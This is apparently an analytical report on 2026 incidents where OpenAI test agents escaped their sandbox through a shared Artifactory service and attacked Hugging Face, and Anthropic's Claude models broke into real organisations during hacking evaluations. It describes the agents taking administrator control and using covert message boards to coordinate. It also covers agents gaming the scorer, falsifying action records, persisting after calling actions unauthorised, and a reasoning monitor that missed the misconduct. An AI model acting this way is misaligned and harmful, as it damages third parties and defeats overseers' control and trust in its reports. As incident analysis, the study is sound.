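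The early date matters because these agents were still in training. A model that is rewarded in training for completing a task by a forbidden route becomes more likely to use similar routes again. OpenAI found that probing of its systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion. Stopping the runs in May would have given OpenAI a chance to repair the training as well as the sandbox, whereas stopping the test in July could only have kept an already trained model from acting. It is uncertain how much an earlier repair would have changed the model, because agents had occasionally found other improvised ways to communicate during training.

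A researcher who saw only a note about a missing protein file might reasonably have thought it a curiosity. Models in training often find unintended shortcuts, and OpenAI's researchers constantly fix the tasks that allow them. Internet access from a closed environment was a clearer warning. It meant that a barrier had failed, which was worth reporting whether or not anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

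In its technical report, OpenAI gives a partial explanation for the silence. It says that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. Researchers may have seen an agent that cheated as a training problem and not told the security staff, who would have seen it as an intruder. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI has not said which team made the discovery.

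### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June agents gained administrator powers over Artifactory and created two accounts for themselves. The next day one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find those that respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

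Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this alert among several that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. It was a stronger warning than the one in May because incident responders had investigated it and understood much of what was happening. They apparently did not find the new administrator accounts, since the only evidence of an unauthorised account that OpenAI mentions comes from its investigation on 5 July.

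OpenAI does not explain the advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym tells agents to hack, so an alarm about hacking may have seemed normal. But the responders had already stopped assuming that the agents' activity was just part of the test. The test required each agent to attack a particular program, and the responders had seen agents exchange messages and move through OpenAI's network, which it did not require.

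Stopping the run would have wasted some computing time and delayed a set of results. The responders did not know how large the danger was, but they could have weighed that modest loss against the trouble of finding out while the agents were still active. The word "advised" suggests that someone else may have had the authority to decide, perhaps the researchers who wanted the results.

### The outage and the restart

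The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that amounted to administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the known route to administrator powers and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

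Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart. That afternoon they set up a new message board by using folder names as messages, through requests that needed no credential. The shared credential was a cause of the first message board, but removing it did not prevent another. The more lasting weakness was that agents in supposedly separate tests still shared a service connected to the internet.

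The intruder was a product of OpenAI's own test, and the company switched that test back on after making its repairs. Those repairs might have been adequate against an outsider, since responders would have closed the route, removed the intruder and watched for a return. Wijk and colleagues report that experiments starting on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI could easily have tested the repairs first by running a few dozen agents and watching them closely for a day or two.

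According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, also wrote on X in August that they had been unaware of it and had been working from a very different theory. Yet responders had found the message board eight days before the incident of 5 July. If the leaders had known, they would have had reason to ask whether other agents had already learned the same tricks, and less reason to be reassured by closing a single route.

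Even without that information, they knew that models under test had taken control of a system outside the sandbox, which was enough to justify a longer pause. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox beforehand and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That is a fair defence for the escape, but a much weaker one for the decision to restart, because by then OpenAI had seen that the agents could find such flaws.

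### From Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's

The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and the main intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had connected the breach with the company's own tests, which were still running.

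The tests ended because of an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, where agents were attacking the company's own systems. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the computers that ran Artifactory.

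On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory during its investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, the two companies might have discovered the connection three days sooner by exchanging technical evidence in their first conversation. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

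OpenAI has not said exactly who had authority over the tests at each stage, so the middle column below is partly inference.

| When | Who could have stopped the agents | What OpenAI has since changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | The team that saw the forbidden access, or the researchers in charge of the training runs | Rules on which behaviour staff must report, and to whom |
| 27 June | The on-call staff, or whoever took their advice | A pause after the most severe alerts, unless responders can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
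| 5 to 7 July | The leaders of the incident response, by refusing a restart | Clearer rules on who may approve a restart |
| 17 July | Anyone in charge of the tests, though nobody had linked them to Hugging Face | Monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models in all tests that use tools |
| 19 July | The responders, who did stop the tests | Tools for halting every test of a given type at once |

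If the 30-minute rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, it would have made a large difference, because a pause at about 12:35 would have come two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The staff on duty knew that the activity was real but apparently thought it acceptable, so they might not have classed the alert as severe. The rule will work only if OpenAI also decides in advance that an agent's escape from its test counts as an emergency, whatever the test is about.

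OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. Its statement described a "highly isolated environment" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had discovered the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion into its systems by itself. The statement did not mention the warnings of May and June, which the investigators may not have known about after only two days of work. The updates of 28 and 29 July did not mention them either. OpenAI's staff described the agents' message boards at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the company disclosed the decision of 27 June three weeks later.

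### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning as they work, and a separate program called a chain-of-thought monitor can search that text for signs of cheating or hacking. Before July, OpenAI used these monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' coding work with AI, but not on the tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

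This estimate probably overstates what OpenAI's monitors could have detected in July. After the intrusion, the company used what it had learned about these agents to improve its monitoring methods, so the current system's ability to recognise their behaviour does not show that the July monitors would have recognised it. Paging staff also helps only if they stop the test, and those who investigated an alert on 27 June did not.

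Still, a much worse monitor would have had many chances to raise an alert. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board between 8 and 13 July. A monitor that flagged one in 1,000 of them would have raised about 70 alerts. The agents were also frank in their reasoning, and one described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before continuing.

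OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that refusals would not hide the models' skill, but a monitor that only read the agents' records would not have changed their scores. OpenAI could therefore have measured the models' full ability while watching them. The computing power required may have been an obstacle, since many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, and the company says it is now devoting much more computing power to monitoring. But if OpenAI could monitor only some of its work, hacking tests with the safeguards off should have been among its highest priorities.

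### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI worded its main admission differently in two documents published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have" done so. The blog post admits more, because "should" means that the company fell short of a standard it accepts, while "could" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is true of almost any incident.

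Journalists mostly quoted the milder version. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* called that wording careful, although its headline claims more than OpenAI did. An earlier response would not necessarily have succeeded, as the repairs of 5 and 6 July showed.

The two documents' different verbs may simply reflect loose editing, since OpenAI published both versions openly. Lawyers could also have written one document and researchers the other, as OpenAI was already facing questions from state attorneys general and an admission of fault can be costly. Another sentence in the blog post is more informative than either verb because it directly addresses causes. OpenAI says there that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings, and passed them on, "also contributed to this incident". The technical report contains nothing as direct.

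OpenAI should have made at least two of the decisions differently. The standard that fitted Equifax was whether people had a specific warning and the time and means to act on it. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had a specific warning, knew which test was involved, and had two weeks before the break-in. On 5 July they had already taken Artifactory offline, so to be cautious they only had to wait longer before starting again. The observation in late May is harder to judge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the team saw or whether it had any control over the runs.

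California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment with too little supervision. The record supports the complaint about supervision, but an attack on another company would have been hard to predict in May. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents in this test had escaped their limits and seized control of an internal service, and further trouble of some kind was likely.

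### Staff who had asked for more monitoring

Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the New York Times story carried by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to their emails.

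The warning is documented in messages that reporters saw. Employees had also asked about weaknesses in OpenAI's software for day-to-day safety management, and said that managers dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly, according to the fuller copy of the same story on the Pan-African News Wire. The employees named Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Stuckey as making many of the everyday security decisions. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, replied that OpenAI took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security.

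The published accounts do not say which tests the employees meant in the emails. If they meant the hacking tests, the lack of monitoring was a choice rather than an oversight. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch date depended on its results. This weakens the explanation that a rush to release products led to the intrusion. Deadlines for other models could still have contributed, by taking up the time of the people who would have built the monitoring or by making managers reluctant to interrupt any test.

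David Robinson worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left after more than three years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, his broader criticism, made in an essay for The Atlantic, is that the company fixes problems only after they appear and has far less redundancy than aviation or nuclear power. The first week of July fits his description well, because OpenAI found a particular hole, closed it and carried on. One episode cannot establish a company's whole culture, but the evidence for this one is the dates OpenAI itself published, not Robinson's opinion.

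According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks*, OpenAI staff said at Black Hat that many teams were putting other work on hold after the intrusion to improve prevention, detection and response. By late August the company had also paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned run. The staff who gave the earlier warnings had been unable to convince managers that the danger justified such delays.

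A later dispute may make such warnings rarer. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that around the beginning of October OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the intrusion. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the intrusion.

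The public evidence does not settle who is right. The three said in a joint letter that colleagues had become afraid to speak up. As with Aschenbrenner's dismissal, employees could become afraid even if the company was in the right. That fear matters because OpenAI needs employees to report odd behaviour by its models before anyone knows whether it is serious.

### What OpenAI has not explained

The largest gap concerns the people who saw the message board. OpenAI has not said how the team noticed it in late May, whom the team told or why the news went no further. It also has not said why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or whether they could have ended it without approval. These details would help to show whether OpenAI needed to give staff the power to stop a test or, if they already had it and did not think the matter serious, to change what it taught them to regard as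 serious.

It is also unclear who approved the restart on 7 July and what they knew. They may have believed that one agent had found one flaw, or known that the problem was wider and judged the repairs sufficient. The technical report also does not explain why the monitors did not cover these tests. Possible reasons include cost, haste and an oversight, and each would call for a different remedy.

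Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap with their finding that the instructions told each agent to use only a specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. Careless permission to cheat is therefore unlikely to explain the attack, although a warning about how to pass the test differs from an order to stay out of other people's computers.

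OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. An outside inquiry with access to staff messages from late May to 7 July could answer most of the open questions, but European law might not require one. The AI Act obliges companies to report serious incidents involving their most capable models, but The Next Web notes that this duty begins only once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the hacking was never put on the market. The American investigations may get further, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents.

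## Was the Hugging Face intrusion human error or a failure of the AI?

OpenAI blames both its models and its own safeguards for the intrusion. In August it listed four ways the models had misbehaved: cheating to earn a high score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. It also admitted that it had not extended the safeguards on its public models to all its internal tests. Many commentators preferred a single explanation. Security specialists mostly blamed the company's carelessness, while others blamed a new kind of AI behaviour that they believed ordinary precautions could not contain.

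### The argument for human error

The argument runs as follows:

1. Isolation, least privilege and layered defences were well-known practices long before 2026.
2. If OpenAI had applied them fully to these tests, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face, or would have done much less damage.
3. OpenAI had the means to apply them.
4. The cause of the intrusion was therefore human.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. On the third, Lily Hay Newman pointed out in WIRED in July that OpenAI had an $850 billion valuation and experienced staff. OpenAI also knew that it was testing hacking skill with safeguards off, so it had more reason than most companies to distrust its own software.

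OpenAI's own record supports the second premise well. The agents got out through one shared service for fetching software, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, described as having broader access than it needed. Once OpenAI discovered the intrusion, it cut the agents off from that service and at first blocked all their outward connections. These steps were disruptive but required no new invention. The agents had later taken over part of OpenAI's research systems, partly by using a Linux flaw that was already public, much as the Equifax thieves had used a published flaw in Struts.

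OpenAI had followed some of the standard advice by giving the agents no direct internet connection, and they got out only through previously unknown flaws. But defence in depth is meant to protect against such flaws. Alex Zenla, chief technology officer of the security firm Edera, told WIRED that other mechanisms should have prevented the intrusion even after one mistake.

### What its supporters say

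Zenla and the consultant Davi Ottenheimer, who called OpenAI's mistakes "dead simple", come closest to making the whole argument. Doug Turner, an engineering director for Google's Chrome browser, supports it less directly. He told WIRED how his team isolates AI models from the internet and said he hoped others would do the same, but he is not quoted on what caused OpenAI's intrusion.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, blames OpenAI's "sloppiness". He argues that companies know language models produce unpredictable plans, so a company that lets a model carry out its plans unattended must restrict what the model can reach. He also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

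That part of his argument holds up well, but his claim that nothing surprising happened, since ExploitGym is meant to test breaking into systems, does not hold up. A critic quoted in OODA Loop's *What Happened* points out that the message board began during training, when there was no hacking test to explain it. OpenAI also describes an agent in training that had to publish a post with a particular time on it. The agent found no way to set the time, so it took administrator control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded the agent.

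In *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, Adam Shostack also blames people. He says OpenAI ran more tests than its staff could follow and paid too much attention to the scores, but he does not argue that better isolation would have stopped the agents. He also objects to the word "escape", because the models stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands elsewhere. He is right about where the models were, but the distinction makes little difference to Hugging Face.

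Ciaran Martin, a director at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called the incident a failure of testing and containment. According to the institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, he said that the model did what it was told and should not have been able to. He is fair to criticise OpenAI for the model being able to do this, but his claim that it did what it was told is wrong about the details, since the instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw in one program.

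Several supporters of this view sell security products or advice. Edera sells security for software containers, a form of isolation. Ottenheimer is a consultant who also makes a free tool for constraining AI agents, and Shostack advises clients on finding weaknesses in their designs. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes the heads of two more security companies, Acalvio and Above Security, who both blamed preventable weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance article recommends buying from specialist AI security suppliers.

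Blaming human error could help sell security products, but so could fear of an unstoppable AI. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the AI, because an unprecedented attacker makes the company look less negligent and its models more impressive. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but OpenAI's record supports the main one, that the shared service gave agents a way out.

### The argument that the AI failed

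The rival view is that the AI was the decisive cause, and that good practice for ordinary software was not enough. The models found unknown flaws, cooperated across tests that were supposed to be separate, and continued after noting that their actions were probably unauthorised. Ordinary software does none of this unless somebody writes it to, and OpenAI did not expect it when designing its protections. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* similarly stresses that the agent pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended.

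The claim about unknown flaws is sound, but easy to overstate. Joshua Wright, who was on the same SANS panel as Martin, found no new techniques in the attack and thought the agents fell well short of the best human hackers. For example, the agents repeated the same actions many times. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since familiar techniques can exploit a previously unknown flaw. The agents also used passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the internet, which took more persistence than ingenuity.

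The agents' cooperation was newer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. One agent assigned work to many others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest.

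Agents that share discoveries weaken layered defences, which rely on each intruder having to find its own way through every layer. Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 agents behind three barriers, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way past each barrier. If the agents work alone, each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three, so the chance that any of them does is about 2 per cent. If they share discoveries, about 200 get past the first barrier and tell the others how. About 200 then get past the second and do the same, so some are almost certain to get past the third. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, also on the panel, said this swarming was the only new behaviour in the incident.

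The example also supports the case for human error, because OpenAI could have kept the agents from communicating. For instance, giving each agent its own software service would have removed the message board. OpenAI's design gave the models a place to cooperate, even though the cooperation itself came from the models.

### What the agents wrote about their own actions

The agents' written reasoning contradicts an early article in Fortune (2026), which said that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. One agent noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. Another wrote that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

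Shostack warns against giving models human motives, and he would probably object to saying that the agents "knew" anything. Whether or not that word applies, the models produced text identifying an action as outside the task and then took the action, so a simple failure to recognise the limit cannot explain what they did.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the hidden code for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the code. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version made no such check and they could have passed by submitting the codes they generated.

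Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands whose recorded results were false. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, apparently meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. They still give some reason to doubt a purely conventional defence, because security staff rely on such records to find out what happened.

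Some agents objected. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation, even though the agents were already using stolen access. No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. The first reason concerns the models' tendencies, while the second is partly due to a gap in OpenAI's arrangements for them.

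The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests never used the board. Whether an agent joined the attack therefore seems to have depended heavily on its circumstances, especially having an impossible task, having a large budget and finding other agents doing the same.

### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven questions agreed with the company, mostly about one week in July. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

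The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the agents but could not rule it out. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators said they had noted any omission that was important to their conclusions.

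The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from large sets of records. The findings on motives are weaker. AI agents classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, while 21 wanted to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. The conclusion that agents recognised their actions as unintended comes from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, which is enough to show that this happened often but not to give a precise rate.

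The agreed scope of the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, so the investigation was likely to find causes there. Its limited coverage of management is therefore no evidence that management mattered less.

### The hundredfold reduction

An experiment that OpenAI ran after the intrusion provides evidence for both sides. Its researchers tested how often a model working on ExploitGym attacked systems outside its task, comparing the brief, general instructions used for research models with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The customer version could reduce the tendency to attack more than a hundredfold.

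This seems at first to support the human explanation. OpenAI already had the better instructions and did not use them. If using them would have removed 99 per cent of the behaviour, the staff's decision not to do so counts as a cause under the counterfactual test.

But the result can equally support the explanation that the AI failed. If the instructions caused the fall, they did so by changing what the model tended to do, because they did not repair the software service or close a network connection. A spreadsheet program does not need an instruction to leave other companies' servers alone, so it is notable that these models' good behaviour depended so much on the instructions.

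The hundredfold fall is also less certain than it appears. OpenAI's technical report gives this result twice, once for the software around ChatGPT and once for Codex, its programming agent, and describes the Codex experiments as preliminary. OpenAI does not name the model it tested or give the number of runs. It also writes only that such a fall "can" happen, so the figure may be the best result rather than the usual one.

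Even an accurate hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. If one agent in ten would attack outside systems, 20,000 agents would include 2,000 attackers, and the reduction would leave 20, which could still share a way out. OpenAI does not say whether its new test included a message board where other agents urged the model to join in, as they did in July.

The reason the rate fell is also unclear. The customer version might make a model refuse hacking tasks altogether, so that it attacks nothing outside the test only because it isn't attempting the test. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to publish the ExploitGym scores under both conditions. If the scores stayed the same, leaving out the better instructions was an easily avoidable mistake, but if they fell sharply, OpenAI had a real reason to leave them out, since it wanted to measure the models' full skill.

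The surrounding software might also have given the model fewer opportunities to attack, without changing its tendencies. OpenAI could separate the effects of the instructions and the software by testing the customer instructions with the research software, and the research instructions with the customer software. Until it does, the experiment is fair evidence that people could have made the attack much less likely, but weaker evidence about why the models behaved as they did. It does not support treating either human error or a failure of the AI as the only explanation.

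OpenAI also applied its "auto-review" system, in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen, to records from the intrusion. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This supports the human-error explanation more simply, because only the safeguard changes while the agents' tendencies stay the same.

### "Preventable by people" and "caused only by people"

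The two arguments reach conflicting conclusions, but nearly all their premises can be true together. OpenAI could have isolated the agents better, and it had the money to do so. The agents also found previously unknown flaws, worked together, and continued after writing that they were out of bounds.

The human-error argument goes wrong in its last step, where it concludes that only people caused the intrusion because people could have prevented it. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger walks out and injures a visitor, the keeper could have prevented the injury by closing the gate. But a tortoise walking out of the same gate would have injured nobody, so the tiger's nature is also a cause. If people's ability to prevent an incident ruled out every other cause, no property of an AI model could ever cause one, because somebody could always have left the model switched off.

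Varadarajan, the head of Acalvio, makes this mistake when he tells Axios that the test environment becomes the vulnerability, "not the model". The weaknesses at Equifax did no harm until outsiders exploited them, but no outsider was involved at OpenAI. An ordinary program in the same sandbox would have fetched its software packages and stopped.

OpenAI had applied good practice only in part, which weakens the argument that the AI failed and that good practice was not enough. The intrusion is little evidence of whether good practice works when fully applied. OpenAI concluded that least privilege and isolation "remain as vital as ever" and called for stricter, overlapping controls, not for a replacement.

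The human explanation is more useful to a manager deciding what to repair first, because a company can close a network connection in a day but may need months to change a model's tendencies. Someone deciding whether to give the same model access to a hospital's computers also needs the AI explanation. The hospital cannot completely isolate a model that works on its computers, so the model's tendencies will matter even if the network is well designed.

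### What remains in dispute

The main open question is whether standard practice, fully applied, would contain models like these. Complete isolation from the internet would very probably have protected Hugging Face, but would not by itself have protected OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents could attack from inside. Standard practice also requires dividing up an internal network, and a strict division might have stopped the agents there too, but nobody has published a test of this with the model that led the attack.

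Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, suggests that good practice itself needs to change. He criticised OpenAI for judging the model's intent only once, at the start of the test (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). New risks can arise during a long task, so each new ability or tool should prompt a fresh decision on whether to continue. This makes the failure a human one, but fixed rules for ordinary programs would not have prevented it.

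Another dispute is over how unusual the main model was. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, with GPT-5.6 Sol making up nearly all the rest. This suggests that the main model was more likely to join in, but the published figures do not establish that, because OpenAI has not said how many agents of each model it launched. If it launched 19 times as many agents of the main model as of Sol, the two models would have been equally likely to take part. The behaviour was not confined to one model, since on 19 July a third, unreleased model regained control of the software service using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

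In a second article, on 26 August, WIRED concluded that gaps in OpenAI's account made it hard to tell how much of the incident was due to the growing abilities of AI agents and how much to OpenAI's design and monitoring. Fuller records could help show how much smaller the intrusion would have been if a single factor had been different. OpenAI is in the best position to find out, because it still has the main model and could run it on the same tasks in a properly isolated copy of the July environment.

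## Anthropic's evaluations left open to the internet, and its changed diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, where it found that its model, Claude, had also broken into real organisations' systems. At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the way people had set up the tests. Six weeks later, after rerunning its models from chosen points in the records with the evidence altered, it concluded that the models had behaved worse than it had thought.

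### The arrangement with Irregular

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, builds simulated computer networks in which AI laboratories test their models' hacking skill before release. In the tests that went wrong, Claude had to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Claude did have access.

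Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the open internet access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and also calls it a misconfiguration. A misconfiguration can be one engineer's mistake, but a misunderstanding means the two companies had different ideas of how the test was supposed to work. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that realistic tests sometimes need it. An open connection may therefore have seemed less unusual to Irregular's engineers than it would have to Anthropic's. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for agreeing the details of each test with its customers.

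Neither company found the open connection before the tests ran. Anthropic says careful checks of every route to the internet and live monitoring of the logs would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Claude reached real systems in very few runs, so a reviewer reading records at random would probably have missed those runs. But the connection was presumably open in every run of the affected tests, so an engineer could have found it by trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment.

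Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. The models had been through their ordinary safety training but, as is usual in hacking tests, ran without the safeguards that stop customers from using Claude to hack.

### Three break-ins

The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had unknowingly given its fictional target almost the same name as a real company. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 failed to get what it needed from the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. Across these runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of the four runs.

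Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that download new packages to inspect them. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into its live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

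The test environment automatically shut down an unnamed research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into an unrelated company. It eventually identified the company as real, labelled it out of scope and stopped.

These attacks used only basic methods, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws. The models still needed considerable ability to keep working on one problem for 10 to 34 hours.

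### The search, and a fourth incident

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents. It notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

The review missed an earlier incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to search the records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting records for METR, the research organisation that had also studied OpenAI's agents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one of the runs dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

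That model had accidentally cut itself off from its target. Unable to finish, it tried to end the task with a command, but a mistake in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

The organisational cause is especially clear here because a working exit would probably have ended this run before the model reached anybody. The model left the test environment by the same route that the research model later used, and Anthropic or Irregular could have closed it months earlier if they had noticed in January.

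Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Anthropic later tested another Claude-based monitor on the records and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated, and flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

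### Why Anthropic first blamed the set-up

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself tends to act in ways its makers don't want. Anthropic reasoned that it had told the models they had no internet access but had mistakenly given it to them, so they had taken real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably".

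Anthropic also pointed out that its models had used an open connection rather than breaking out, had pursued only their assigned task, and had shown no goals of their own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction clarifying that the models had not "escaped". The most recent of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real.

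This diagnosis never fitted Opus 4.7 well. Anthropic itself reported in July that the model recognised it was attacking a real company and continued. The diagnosis seemed to fit Mythos 5 better, since that model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

On 9 September, Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to two faults. The first, which it calls biased reasoning, is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both, but its pre-release tests had not shown that they could be this severe.

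Anthropic also admitted that in July it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out or misdescribe what led the model to act.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems by showing fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the system as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

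That gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies saw each piece without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. People who had been told this would also be slower to believe that the access was real.

A second test avoids this problem. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. The figure later fell almost to zero and was still that low when the model published the package. The false statement had not changed, and the evidence that the internet was real had grown, so neither can explain the fall. The model's commitment to its plan is a more likely explanation.

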